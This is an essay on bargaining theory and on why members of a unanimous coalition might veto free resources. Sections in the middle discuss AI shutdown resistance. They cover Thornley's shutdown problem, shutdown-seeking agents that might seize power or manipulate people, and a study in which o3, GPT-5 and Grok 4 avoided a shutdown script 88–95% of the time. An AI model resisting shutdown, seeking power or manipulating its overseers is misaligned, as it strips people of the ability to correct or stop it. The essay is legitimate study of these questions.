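Such an approximation is useful if small departures from the ideal make only a small difference, as they do when every member stands to gain. When the coalition gained influence over the council and tossed a coin to decide which member to favour, each member's chance of success rose from 1/3 to 3/8. Both would still accept the influence if keeping it lowered their utility by less than 1/24. But the librarian gains nothing from the greenhouse, so would veto it if its upkeep lowered the librarian's utility by even 0.01. A rival's reaction can also do much more harm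 than upkeep. In the bridge example, it lowers each member's utility from 3 to 1, even though the bridge needs no upkeep. Tarsney's reply is therefore most convincing for resources that every member can use, that need little upkeep and that don't provoke anyone else.

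## Goals that acquisition itself defeats

Even if the neighbour's two free plots cost nothing to keep and provoke nobody, a member may lose if the coalition accepts them. For example, that member may want the coalition to own no more than ten plots. Premise 2, that members care about outcomes and not about the acquiring itself, excludes such members. Their goals may concern the coalition's conduct, other people's power or the coalition's existence. Members who care only about outcomes can also block an acquisition if their goals are directly opposed.

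### The coalition's own conduct

A member might want the coalition to stay poor, with a utility of 1 if the coalition owns at most ten plots at the end of the year and 0 otherwise. If the coalition accepts the two plots in January, it can still satisfy this goal by giving them away before December, so premise 1 holds. But the gardener would rather keep the plots and can veto giving them away, so premise 3 fails. The member who wants the coalition to stay poor will foresee the veto and object to accepting the plots in January.

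Now suppose the member's utility is 1 only if the coalition never owns more than ten plots. Giving the plots away no longer helps, because the coalition will already have owned twelve. If outcomes include the coalition's history, accepting the plots removes every outcome this member values, and premise 1 fails. If outcomes don't include that history, premise 2 fails.

A rule against seizing land is narrower. Suppose a member's utility is the number of libraries, minus 100 if the coalition ever takes land by force. This member vetoes any seizure that would add fewer than 100 libraries but doesn't object to receiving the same land as a gift. A member with the same penalty for broken promises would object only to acquisitions the coalition has promised not to make.

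Thornley (2024) gives a precise version of premise 2 in *The shutdown problem*, which considers AI agents that can affect whether someone presses their shutdown button. He proves, under six assumptions, that an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

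In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that this assumption holds once a human has asked the agent to shut down. An agent that respects human preferences may prefer complying with the request to resisting it, even if everything that follows is the same either way. Thorstad compares this to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a coalition member might want more land unless the neighbours have asked the coalition not to take it.

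Thorstad also describes a reason to comply that is consistent with premise 2. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could lead to disaster, so an agent that cares only about outcomes may decide to stop. Such an agent would continue if it learned that the request was based on a mistake, whereas an agent that values compliance for its own sake might still stop.

### Who holds power

Suppose a third member's utility is 1 if the town council alone controls what happens to the vacant plot, and 0 otherwise. If the coalition gains influence over the council and never uses it, the chances of a garden, a library and a vacant plot all stay at 1/3, so the gardener and the librarian are as well off as before. But the third member's utility falls from 1 to 0, because the council now decides only as long as the coalition lets it. Premise 2 fails because this member cares about what the coalition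 could do, even if the coalition never does it.

This member doesn't object to every gain in power. A better way to build greenhouses, for example, would take nothing from the council. But Tarsney argues that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, those that seek power will also, to some extent, seek to disempower others. He leaves open exactly when this happens, so it is unclear how often this member would need to use its veto.

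If a single agent is concerned for other people's control, its other goals might outweigh that concern. But if the concern belongs to a separate subagent and decisions must be unanimous, that subagent can veto the acquisition.

### Directly opposed goals

Let the gardener's utility u₁ be the probability of a garden on the vacant plot, and let an opponent have the utility u₂ = −u₁. Both care only about outcomes, so premise 2 holds. Without influence over the council, the probability of a garden is 1/3. With influence, the coalition can keep that probability or choose any other from 1/4 to 1/2, so premise 1 also holds. The gardener's highest attainable utility rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the opponent's from −1/3 to −1/4.

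The gardener's attainable utility is the maximum of u₁ over the option set, and the opponent's is minus the minimum of u₁. They add up to

V₁ + V₂ = max u₁ − min u₁,

which measures how much the two members have to fight over. In this example it rises from 0 to 1/4.

Their realised utilities, however, always add up to zero, so premise 3 holds only if the coalition leaves the probability of a garden at 1/3. If the gardener will direct the influence, the opponent's utility will fall from −1/3 to −1/2, so the opponent vetoes the acquisition. Tossing a coin to decide who directs the influence helped both the gardener and the librarian, but the opponent would still lose, because the overall probability of a garden would rise to 3/8.

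Even a slight shared interest can make agreement possible. If the opponent also places a little value on libraries, the coalition could use its influence to make a library more likely and a vacant plot less likely, while leaving the probability of a garden at 1/3. The opponent would gain, and the gardener would have no reason to object.

### Goals that can be satisfied

A member with a satiable goal eventually stops gaining from more resources. Suppose a member's utility is 1 if the coalition has at least three gardens and 0 otherwise, and the coalition already has five. This member gains nothing from two more free plots but doesn't object to them. But if looking after the plots would lower each member's utility by even 0.001, this member would veto them, just as the librarian vetoed the greenhouse.

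Uncertainty can make a member with a satiable goal want more. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, imagine an AI agent whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. The agent maximises expected utility and never gives a possible event a probability of zero. After making a thousand paperclips, it still thinks it may have failed, so it makes more. Goldstein and Robinson call this *entrenchment* and warn that it could continue until the agent competes with humanity for resources. If the goal is exactly a thousand paperclips, the agent has no reason to make extra ones, but it may keep counting those it has.

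Suppose that each garden has a 0.9 chance of surviving the winter, independently of the others, and that a member needs at least three of them to survive. The probability that at least three survive is 0.9914 with five gardens, 0.9987 with six, and 0.9998 with seven. If the upkeep of each new garden lowers every member's utility by 0.005, this member approves the sixth garden, which raises the probability by about 0.007, and vetoes the seventh, which raises it by only about 0.001.

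### Agents that seek their own shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent can't keep entrenching itself after it succeeds, because once it has shut down it can't keep checking that it did. They add that an agent can be certain it hasn't yet ceased to exist as long as it is thinking, whereas it might wrongly believe it has made a thousand paperclips.

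To get work from a shutdown-seeking agent, its designers would block it from shutting down until it did its tasks. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe with a code that only a skilled hacker could crack. An agent that can't hack would do its tasks to earn access to the button. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill to harm people.

The agent's utility is 1 if it shuts down and 0 otherwise. This is a goal about an outcome, so the agent has the usual reason to want anything that would help it reach the button. But the argument that agents want to survive fails here. It depends on an agent being able to get the same outcome by surviving and doing nothing as by being destroyed, and this agent achieves its goal only in the second case.

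A shutdown-seeking agent may therefore seek power before it shuts down. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, warns that it "may yet accrue power" while it cannot shut itself down, possibly as a means of shutting down. He also worries that it might blow up the world along with itself, or first create other powerful AI systems to ensure that its shutdown succeeds.

Goldstein and Robinson accept that an agent might want to disempower humanity first if it feared that a failed attempt at shutdown would be its last. They reply that people might stop it from taking power, so trying to shut down immediately would be more reliable. Suppose an immediate attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and an attempt after taking power succeeds with probability 0.99. If failing to take power would make shutdown impossible, the agent should try to take power first only when its chance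 of taking power is above about 91 per cent, since 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.91. People who noticed what it was doing could also let it shut down.

Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that shutdown-seeking agents would manipulate people into switching them off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that designers could make misbehaviour a worse route to shutdown than doing the task. For example, if an agent misbehaved, designers might cut its computing power until it could barely act, without switching it off. This requires designers to anticipate how an agent might misbehave, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers could learn from failures, because a failed design would end in shutdown.

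*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which an agent whose goal is to shut down never does. Steps towards shutdown are useful to the agent, but it may come to treat them as rewarding in themselves. It then has a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

In a coalition with the gardener and the librarian, a shutdown-seeking member can veto anything that makes shutdown less likely, even though the others would veto shutting the coalition down. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a power cut will shut down the coalition and destroy its five gardens and five libraries. A free generator would remove this risk. The gardener and the librarian would each gain 0.2 × 5 = 1, but the shutdown-seeking member would lose 0.2, so it would veto the generator. It wouldn't mind two free plots if they had no effect on the chance of shutdown.

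### How common such goals are

Tarsney discusses aversion to power-seeking as a possible "non-consequentialist" preference, though he isn't sure it must be strictly non-consequentialist. He concedes that such preferences would undermine his strongest kind of result, in which random agents choose power with probability 1. We can't be certain that an agent will do something if it might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to doing it. His weaker results rely on the claim that, when we don't know an agent's preferences, aversion is no more likely than attraction.

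To put his argument in symbols, let g be the positive amount an agent gains from having more options, and b the value it places on the acquisition itself. Any positive b is as likely as the corresponding negative one. The agent makes the acquisition if g + b > 0. This holds when b is zero or positive, and also when b is negative but smaller in size than g, so the agent is at least as likely as not to make the acquisition.

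This symmetry helps much less under a unanimity rule, because one member's attraction doesn't cancel another's aversion. Suppose 5 per cent of possible members are strongly averse to acquiring resources, 5 per cent are equally attracted to it, and the rest care only about the benefits. A randomly chosen member accepts a free gain with probability 0.95. Ten members all accept with probability 0.60, and fifty with probability 0.08.

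Ignorance is also a doubtful starting point, since real goals are not drawn at random. Tarsney himself allows that AI agents may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. Thorstad raises this objection to a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. On his reading, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. In some new situations, most of these functions favour staying on, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

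Thorstad replies, as he did about counting permutations, that giving an agent more bad options hardly makes it more likely to choose one. Someone who finds a pet albino snake unattended will probably leave it alone, because they have learned from other situations that stealing is wrong. Thorstad argues that leading AI models also learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases.

In a reply to critics of a draft of his paper, Gallow says that anyone who rejects his probability distribution over an agent's desires should say which one to use instead. Using his own, he finds that a bias towards keeping more choices open competes with a bias against power-seeking plans, which leave more to chance. He has no idea which bias would be stronger in the case his critics raised.

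In a study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When a user prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

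Two of these 2025 models almost always complied once asked, much like Thorstad's dog. But the study used a single task with nothing serious at stake, so it doesn't show how the models would respond if complying meant giving up something important. The study also gives little support for treating aversion and attraction as equally likely, since a short instruction changed the behaviour so much. Designers who want to limit an agent's power have reason to instil an aversion, while training that rewards winning or making money may instil an attraction.

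### One averse member under three rules

The table shows what happens when a third member joins the gardener and the librarian. In the first four rows, the coalition would use two free plots for one garden and one library. In the last row, it considers the free generator. Each member has a weight of 1 in the weighted sum.

| Third member | Changes (gardener, librarian, third) | Unanimity | Majority | Weighted sum |
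|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already has enough gardens | (+1, +1, 0) | Accept | Accept | +2, accept |
| Already has enough gardens, with upkeep of 0.1 per member | (+0.9, +0.9, −0.1) | Refuse | Accept | +1.7, accept |
| Has goals opposed to the gardener's | (+1, +1, −1) | Refuse | Accept | +1, accept |
| Loses 3 if accepting breaks a promise | (+1, +1, −3) | Refuse | Accept | −1, refuse |
| Seeks shutdown | (+1, +1, −0.2) | Refuse | Accept | +1.8, accept |

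Under majority rule, one member that opposes an acquisition can't stop the other two, however much it would lose. But if the third member's goals are opposed to the gardener's, those two members' votes cancel out whenever an acquisition affects the number of gardens, and the librarian's vote decides.

In a weighted sum, whether an aversion stops the acquisition depends on its strength. The promise-keeper would fail to stop it if breaking the promise lowered its utility by 1.5 instead of 3. Two directly opposed members with weights w₁ and w₂ contribute (w₁ − w₂)u₁ to the sum, so the coalition favours the one with the greater weight. If the weights are equal, the number of gardens has no effect on the total unless another member cares about it.

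The choice of rule matters even more for the shutdown-seeking member. Let w be its weight and p the probability that the coalition shuts down. The weighted sum is 10(1 − p) + wp, since the coalition has ten gardens and libraries. The coalition accepts the generator if w is below 10 and refuses it if w is above 10, but in the second case it would also shut itself down immediately if it could. Under a unanimity rule, the shutdown-seeking member can block the generator while the gardener and the librarian block shutdown, so p stays at 0.2.

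## Whether every member's share grows with the total

A member can lose from a free acquisition even if it cares only about outcomes and shares some interests with everyone else, because a reasonable way of deciding how to use the new resources may leave it with less than before. Premise 3 assumes this won't happen, and bargaining theory helps show when that assumption holds.

A *bargaining problem* consists of a feasible set, which contains every profile of utilities the members could jointly achieve, and a *disagreement point*, which is the profile they get if bargaining fails. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that selects one feasible profile for each problem.

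Suppose the coalition owns one building site. A large library would give the gardener 0 and the librarian 1. A smaller library with a garden would give the gardener 0.6 and the librarian 0.9. If they can't agree, the site stays empty and both get 0, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). They can also toss a weighted coin to choose between designs, or build a library and keep it closed, so the feasible set is a four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.6, 0).

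A neighbour then offers them free water from a spring. With it they could build a library with a much better garden. This design would give the gardener 1 but the librarian 0.85, because a pond would take up some of the library's space. The new feasible set has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.85) and (1, 0). It contains the old set, since both old designs remain possible. The attainable-utility vector rises from (0.6, 1) to (1, 1), so a librarian in sole charge would do equally well with or without the water.

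### Four bargaining solutions

Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, singles out two solutions whose results don't depend on the units of anyone's utility. The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the members' gains over the disagreement point,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where dᵢ is member i's utility if bargaining fails. On the upper edge of the old set, the librarian gets 1 − g/6 when the gardener gets g, so the product is g(1 − g/6). It grows all the way along the edge, and the coalition chooses (0.6, 0.9). On the upper edge of the new set the librarian gets 1 − 0.15g. The product again grows all the way along, and the coalition chooses (1, 0.85). The gardener's utility rises by two-thirds while the librarian's falls by about 6 per cent, a trade that raises the product from 0.54 to 0.85.

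The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each member the same fraction of its largest possible gain. If mᵢ is the most that member i could get without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point, the coalition chooses the best profile at which

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

In the old set, the gardener could get at most 0.6 and the librarian at most 1. Each gets 10/11 of its maximum, so the gardener gets 0.545 and the librarian 0.909. In the new set, both maxima are 1 and each member gets 0.870. The water raised the gardener's maximum, and therefore the gardener's claim on the site, but did not change the librarian's maximum.

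The *egalitarian solution* gives all members the same gain, u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂, and makes it as large as possible. The *utilitarian solution* maximises the sum of utilities. The table also includes the *leximin* rule, which makes the lowest utility as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

| Solution | Without water | With water | Change for the librarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.6, 0.9) | (1, 0.85) | −0.05 |
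| Utilitarian | (0.6, 0.9) | (1, 0.85) | −0.05 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.545, 0.909) | (0.870, 0.870) | −0.04 |
| Leximin | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.870, 0.870) | −0.03 |
| Egalitarian | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.870, 0.870) | +0.27 |

The librarian would veto the water under four of the five rules, although it costs nothing and removes no option. The coalition could use the water to benefit both members by building the better garden with probability 0.64 and the large library otherwise, which would give the profile (0.64, 0.904). But none of the rules in the table selects that profile.

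### The price of equal gains

The egalitarian solution protects the librarian in this example because it gives the librarian only 0.6 in the old set. At (0.6, 0.6), the coalition has built the smaller library and keeps it closed a third of the time so that the librarian gets no more than the gardener. Keeping it open all the time would help the librarian and hurt nobody. The leximin rule avoids this waste, but it gives the librarian 0.9 at the start, and that share can fall when the set grows.

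Moulin draws the same distinction. If perfect equality never requires waste, all members' utilities rise and fall together, so nobody loses when resources grow. Otherwise, leximin can leave someone worse off when resources grow. In his example, three people want to play tennis. Ann enjoys hitting a ball against a wall as much as playing with someone, while Bob and Chris only enjoy playing with a partner. With one racquet, leximin gives it to Ann, who plays all the time. With two racquets, the three possible pairs take turns, so Ann plays only two-thirds of the time.

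Thomson (2007) explains in *Fair Allocation Rules* why no member loses from a larger feasible set when all members gain equally. The larger set lets them move further up the line on which their gains are equal and never forces them down it. Ehud Kalai's 1977 characterisation of the egalitarian solution rests on this fact. Kalai required that no member get less when the feasible set grows, and the egalitarian solution is the only rule that meets this requirement among those that treat members symmetrically and never select a profile when another is better for everyone.

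The example shows how the proof works. The square of all profiles in which each member gets between 0 and 0.870 is symmetric, so a symmetric rule gives both members the same utility. The rule must choose (0.870, 0.870) because every other equal profile in the square is worse for both. The feasible set with water contains this square. If nobody may lose from the larger set, each member must get at least 0.870 there, so the rule must again choose (0.870, 0.870), the only profile in the set that gives both members that much.

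The same argument determines the result without water. Suppose we enlarge the old set slightly by adding the profile (0.603, 0). The highest equal profile is then about (0.601, 0.601), and neither member can gain from there without the other losing, so the rule must choose it. The librarian therefore can't get more than about 0.601 in the old set. Smaller enlargements bring this limit down toward 0.6, so the rule has to waste up to 0.3 of the librarian's utility.

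Equal gains also require a common unit. If the coalition counts the gardener's utility double, the egalitarian profile in the original units is (0.462, 0.923) without water and (0.465, 0.930) with it. Both members still gain, as they would in any fixed unit, but the gardener's gain shrinks from 0.27 to less than 0.004. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution measures each member against its own maximum, so the coalition doesn't have to choose a unit. But that maximum changes with the acquisition, so the solution lacks a fixed unit's guarantee that both members gain.

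### When the goods increase

Kalai's requirement covers every enlargement of a feasible set. *Resource monotonicity* is weaker because it covers only enlargements that come from having more goods to divide. It holds if increasing the total amount of one good, with the other goods unchanged, never leaves any member worse off. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, point out that when it fails, someone has an incentive to destroy goods or sabotage their discovery. In a coalition, a member with a veto can block the acquisition instead.

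If two members divide a single good, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both resource monotonic, meaning that neither member loses when the total grows, according to Chun and Thomson's *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988). Suppose the members divide land, and each extra plot adds less to a member's utility than the one before. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their utilities, which is highest when a little more land would raise both utilities by the same percentage. That percentage falls as a member's share grows. If the total grew and one member's share shrank, the other's share would have to grow, and the two percentages would no longer match.

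The utilitarian solution also passes in this case, but it can fail if a member has increasing returns. Suppose the librarian gets a utility of 1 from each plot, and the gardener, who wants a botanical garden, gets x²/10 from x plots. With five plots, the sum of their utilities is highest if the librarian has them all. With twenty, it is highest if the gardener has them all, so the librarian's utility falls from 5 to 0.

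Chun and Thomson found that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stop being resource monotonic once there are two goods. Moulin gives an example of how this happens. Suppose each unit of the gardener's utility takes half an hour of labour and one hour of machine time, while each unit of the librarian's takes one hour of labour and half an hour of machine time. The coalition has 12 hours of each. The gardener gets 4 hours of labour and 8 of machine time, the librarian gets 8 hours of labour and 4 of machine time, and each has a utility of 8.

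Now suppose the coalition gains 12 more hours of machine time. Labour becomes the only scarce good, and the gardener gets two units of utility from each hour of it, while the librarian gets one. Under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, they split the labour equally, so the gardener's utility rises to 12 and the librarian's falls to 6. Under the utilitarian solution, all the labour goes to the gardener, and the profile is (24, 0). The egalitarian solution keeps the profile at (8, 8) and leaves the extra machine time unused.

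A gain in ability can hurt the member who acquires it. In another of Moulin's examples, a gardener and a librarian each have 20 hours to divide between leisure and growing corn, and each person's utility is the smaller of their leisure and their corn. If each hour of work produces one unit of corn, both can have a utility of 10. Suppose the gardener becomes twice as productive. Under the egalitarian solution, both rise to 12. Under the Nash solution, the gardener stays at 10 and the librarian rises to 15. Under the utilitarian solution, the gardener works more than 13 hours, the librarian doesn't work at all, and their utilities are 6.7 and 20. This maximizes the sum because an hour of work uses up the same amount of leisure whoever does it, but the gardener produces twice as much corn. A gardener who expected the utilitarian solution would veto a tool that only the gardener could use.

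Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, consider two people who divide a stock of inputs, which each then uses to produce something separately. They prove that only the egalitarian solution, which gives both people equal utilities, meets three requirements: the division is efficient, people with identical utility functions get equal utilities, and nobody loses when the technology improves.

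Giving each member half of everything fails only on efficiency. Suppose each member needs two plots to build anything and the coalition has exactly two. One plot is useless to either member, but a coin toss for both plots gives each an even chance of being able to build. Chen and Maskin show that the obvious fix, starting from equal halves and sharing any further gain in utility equally, also fails.

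Chen and Maskin also describe an earlier theorem by the economist John Roemer about people who only divide goods and consume them. Roemer used efficiency, symmetry, continuity and resource monotonicity. He added an axiom that the result must not change if the goods only one person likes are given out before bargaining over the rest. These axioms again lead to an egalitarian rule. Chen and Maskin note that in Roemer's setting the added axiom already implies that the result depends only on utilities, not on the goods that produce them.

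### Growth and the right to an equal share

A coalition may want to promise its members that none will be worse off than they would be with an equal share of every good. Moulin and Thomson, in *Can everyone benefit from growth* (1988), prove that no rule can combine this promise with efficiency and resource monotonicity.

Labour and machine time are enough to show the conflict. With 12 hours of labour and 24 of machine time, an equal share is 6 hours of labour and 12 of machine time, which is worth 12 to the gardener and 6 to the librarian. The coalition can't give either of them more without breaking its promise to the other, so the profile must be (12, 6). If the coalition has 24 hours of labour and 12 of machine time instead, the same reasoning gives (6, 12).

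With only 12 hours of each, the coalition has fewer resources than in either of these cases. The librarian gets only 6 with extra machine time, and the gardener gets only 6 with extra labour, so resource monotonicity implies that neither can get more than 6 here. But the coalition could give 8 to each, so (6, 6) is inefficient.

Thomson reports that the conflict remains if the coalition guarantees each member any percentage of the total, however small, and disappears only if there is no guarantee. One rule that works without a guarantee chooses a fixed reference bundle, such as one hour of labour with two of machine time. It then gives each member a share that they consider as good as a certain number of these bundles, with the same number for everyone. In the example, doubling the machine time raises both members' utilities, from (9.6, 4.8) to (12, 6), and nobody has to compare those utilities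 directly. But the librarian starts with 4.8, which is less than the 6 that an equal share of the original goods would provide.

These impossibility results depend on goods that work best in combination. Thomson notes that an ordinary market can satisfy all three requirements if the goods are substitutes (people buy more of one when the price of another rises) and richer people buy more of every good. Each person starts with an equal share and trades at market prices, and nobody loses when there is more to trade.

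### Goods and chores with additive values

The conflict also disappears if members have additive utilities, meaning that each item is worth the same to a member whatever else they have. Bogomolnaia and Moulin study the *competitive rule*, which gives every member the same budget of tokens and sets prices at which they buy exactly what is available. With additive utilities, the rule maximises the product of utilities, as the Nash solution does. They prove that the rule is resource monotonic, and it always leaves each member at least as well off as with an equal share of everything.

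A rule that equalises the fraction of the whole that each member gets can fail even here. Suppose three members divide three plots, and each values a different plot at 3 and the other two at 1. Each takes its favourite and gets 3 out of a possible 5. A fourth plot then becomes available, worth nothing to the first member and 4 to each of the others. Under the competitive rule, the other two split the new plot and the first member keeps its own. But the other two now have 5 out of a possible 9 each, which is a smaller fraction than the first member's 3 out of 5. To equalise the fractions, the coalition has to take 4/59 of the first member's plot and divide it between the other two, so the first member ends up with less than it had before the fourth plot became available.

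Land that varies from place to place fits this model if the value of two pieces together is the sum of their separate values. Economists call dividing such land cake-cutting. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, prove that maximising the product of utilities is resource monotonic in this setting. Within a natural family of rules that maximise some measure of total welfare, it is the only rule that is resource monotonic and also guarantees each of n people at least 1/n of the cake by their own valuation.

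Adding a good helps everyone, but removing a chore that everyone dislikes may not. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) proves that, with three or more people and at least two chores, no efficient rule can ensure both that removing a chore helps everyone and that each person gets a fair share. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) extends the result to two people, for rules that always select a single profile of utilities.

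Suppose that the gardener loses 1 unit of utility by weeding and 4 by cataloguing books, while the librarian loses 4 by weeding and 1 by cataloguing. If each does the easier chore, each loses 1. The coalition then considers a machine that does all the weeding. Only the cataloguing would remain, and a fair split would give each member half of it. The gardener's loss would rise from 1 to 2, and the librarian's would fall to 0.5. The gardener would therefore veto the machine, even though it does the gardener's own chore.

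Dividing the two original chores differently can't solve the problem. The gardener would lose 2 if the weeding were removed, and by the same reasoning the librarian would lose 2 if the cataloguing were removed. For neither removal to hurt anyone, each member would have to lose at least 2 while both chores remain, even though they could lose only 1 each.

### One decision for everyone

The competitive rule applies when each member can take a separate share. Many coalitions instead make a single choice that affects all their members, such as what to build on one site. Economists call something shared this way a public good. Moulin's example is a facility, such as a post office, that a town must put in one place.

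The town lies along a road that runs from A through B, C and D to E. The distances are 6 miles from A to B, 5 from B to C, 5 from C to D and 6 from D to E. People live evenly spread along the road, and each wants the facility as close as possible. The best place is C, the midpoint. Nobody is more than 11 miles away, and someone who lives at C doesn't have to travel.

The town then gains three new roads that meet at a junction X, which is 3 miles from B, 3 miles from D and 4 miles from C. Nobody lives on the new roads, and the old road stays as it was. If the town minimises the longest journey, it now moves the facility to X, because nobody lives more than 9 miles from there. The average journey also falls slightly, from 5.5 miles to 5.4. But a person at C now travels 4 miles, and more than a third of the town, everyone who lives less than 4 miles from C, has a longer journey than before.

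These people lose because the roads make possible a different compromise that the town prefers. They don't object to the roads themselves, which wouldn't lengthen their journeys if the facility stayed at C. The librarian loses from the spring water in the same way. In both cases the members can't protect themselves by keeping their old shares, because the facility can only be in one place at a time and there are no separate shares to keep.

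As with the well, the outcome depends on what the veto covers. If the residents near C could veto moving the facility, they could accept the roads, and the town would still benefit from the roads for other journeys.

### When members can safely agree

A coalition that makes joint choices can still be safe if its present compromise is poor. Moulin shows that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions guarantee each of n members at least 1/n of its largest possible gain:

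uᵢ ≥ dᵢ + (mᵢ − dᵢ)/n.

As long as the disagreement point stays the same, an acquisition can't hurt a member whose largest possible gain afterwards is at least n times what it gains now.

For the single plot that can hold either a garden or a library, both solutions choose a fair coin toss, which gives each member 0.5. This is the guaranteed minimum, so neither member can lose from an acquisition that leaves its own maximum at 1 or above. By contrast, the formula guarantees only 0.5 to the librarian who already gets 0.9, and it rules out a loss only if that librarian's maximum rises to at least 1.8. Under these two solutions, members whose goals conflict sharply may therefore be at less risk from growth than members who have found a good compromise.

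The utilitarian solution does not protect members in this way. It can reduce a member's utility to zero, as it did when the coalition gained machine time. A member who expects the coalition to maximise the sum of utilities therefore has reason to examine each acquisition separately.

Members of a coalition that divides goods can confidently agree to acquire more if the goods are substitutes and they divide them by the competitive rule, or if they give each member an equal gain, measured in a fixed unit, and tolerate some waste. They have the least reason for confidence if the goods work only in combination, if they are dividing chores, or if a single decision applies to all of them. In those cases, a gain for the coalition may still leave one member worse off unless the members agree on how to use the new resources before accepting them.

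## Agreement when the division of future gains is unsettled

The librarian had reason to veto the free spring water, even though the coalition could have used it to benefit both members. Whether the librarian gained or lost would depend on where bargaining started once the water arrived.

Without the water, the Nash solution gives the gardener 0.6 and the librarian 0.9. Suppose the coalition will stay at (0.6, 0.9) unless both members agree on a use for the water. This profile is then the disagreement point. With the water, the librarian can get 1 − 0.15g when the gardener gets g, so the Nash solution maximises

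(g − 0.6)(0.1 − 0.15g).

This is highest at about (0.633, 0.905). Both members gain, so neither objects to the water.

Now suppose their building permit lapses when the water arrives, and the council will issue a new one only if both members sign. Either member can keep the site empty by refusing, so bargaining restarts from (0, 0) and ends at (1, 0.85). The librarian foresees this and vetoes the water.

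The gardener could promise to settle for (0.633, 0.905), but once the water was flowing, the gardener would do better to refuse to sign and hold out for 1. If the librarian thinks the gardener will keep the promise with probability q, accepting the water is worth 0.905q + 0.85(1 − q) to the librarian, which is at least 0.9 only if q is at least 91 per cent. Even if the gardener promised the librarian the whole gain, (0.6, 0.91), the librarian would need to be 83 per cent confident, because the librarian would lose 0.05 if the gardener broke the promise and gain only 0.01 if the gardener kept it.

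### Promises that a stronger member can break

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. An agreement would benefit everyone, but at least one party will later have reason to break it, and nobody can enforce it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

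Fearon applies the same reasoning to states that gain by attacking first. Suppose two parties dispute something worth 1. Whoever strikes first wins it with probability 0.7, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. If both strike at once, each wins half the time and expects 0.4, so both would rather share equally and get 0.5. But a party that strikes first expects 0.6, so each needs at least 0.6 to leave the other alone, and those shares would add up to more than 1.

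A commitment problem can also arise when power shifts over time. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes parties who divide a stream of benefits but can't bind themselves to future divisions. Each can use force to secure a share permanently, but doing so destroys part of the stream.

Suppose the gardener and the librarian divide a yearly grant of 1, and each values a unit of utility next year at 0.9 today, so the whole stream of grants is worth 10. Either member can sue to win the whole stream permanently, but legal costs would destroy a fifth of its value. The librarian would win today with probability 0.7, so a lawsuit now is worth 5.6 to the librarian and 2.4 to the gardener. Next year the gardener's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.8, so a lawsuit then will be worth 6.4 to the gardener.

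The librarian will go to court unless the gardener offers at least 5.6. But from next year the gardener won't accept less than 6.4, which is worth 5.76 today. Even if the librarian takes this year's entire grant, the gardener can't credibly promise the librarian more than 10 − 5.76 = 4.24 in total. The librarian therefore goes to court now, although both would prefer a split of 6 for the librarian and 4 for the gardener.

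Let B be the value of the stream, Mᵢ(t) what member i can secure by force at time t, and δ the discount factor. Powell's condition for such a breakdown, when member 1 is the one growing stronger, is

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures the shift in power, which is 3.36 in the example, and the right side is what the parties would save by not fighting, which is 2. If the gardener's chance of winning rose only to 0.5, the shift would be 1.2, and the parties could reach an agreement. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same mechanism in explanations of revolutions, civil wars and high public debt.

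A coalition member with a veto can refuse an acquisition that would shift power, without going to court, and the coalition then loses whatever the acquisition would have added. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a similar argument about economic growth in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000). Rulers who expect to stay in power can let a new technology spread and then tax the proceeds, so a loss of income alone gives them little reason to block it. They have a stronger reason if the technology threatens their hold on power, because without power they could no longer make sure they were compensated. Similarly, losing some space to a pond would matter less to the librarian if the librarian could still insist on something in return.

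### When nobody knows who will gain

In the spring water case, both members know who will lose. Often members don't know this, and *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how that can change a vote. In its example, an economic reform will certainly help the 40 per cent of people who work in one sector. Of the 60 per cent who work in the other, a third will be able to move to the first sector and gain too, and the rest will lose. Each person gains or loses 0.2. If everyone knew how they would fare, 60 per cent would vote for the reform.

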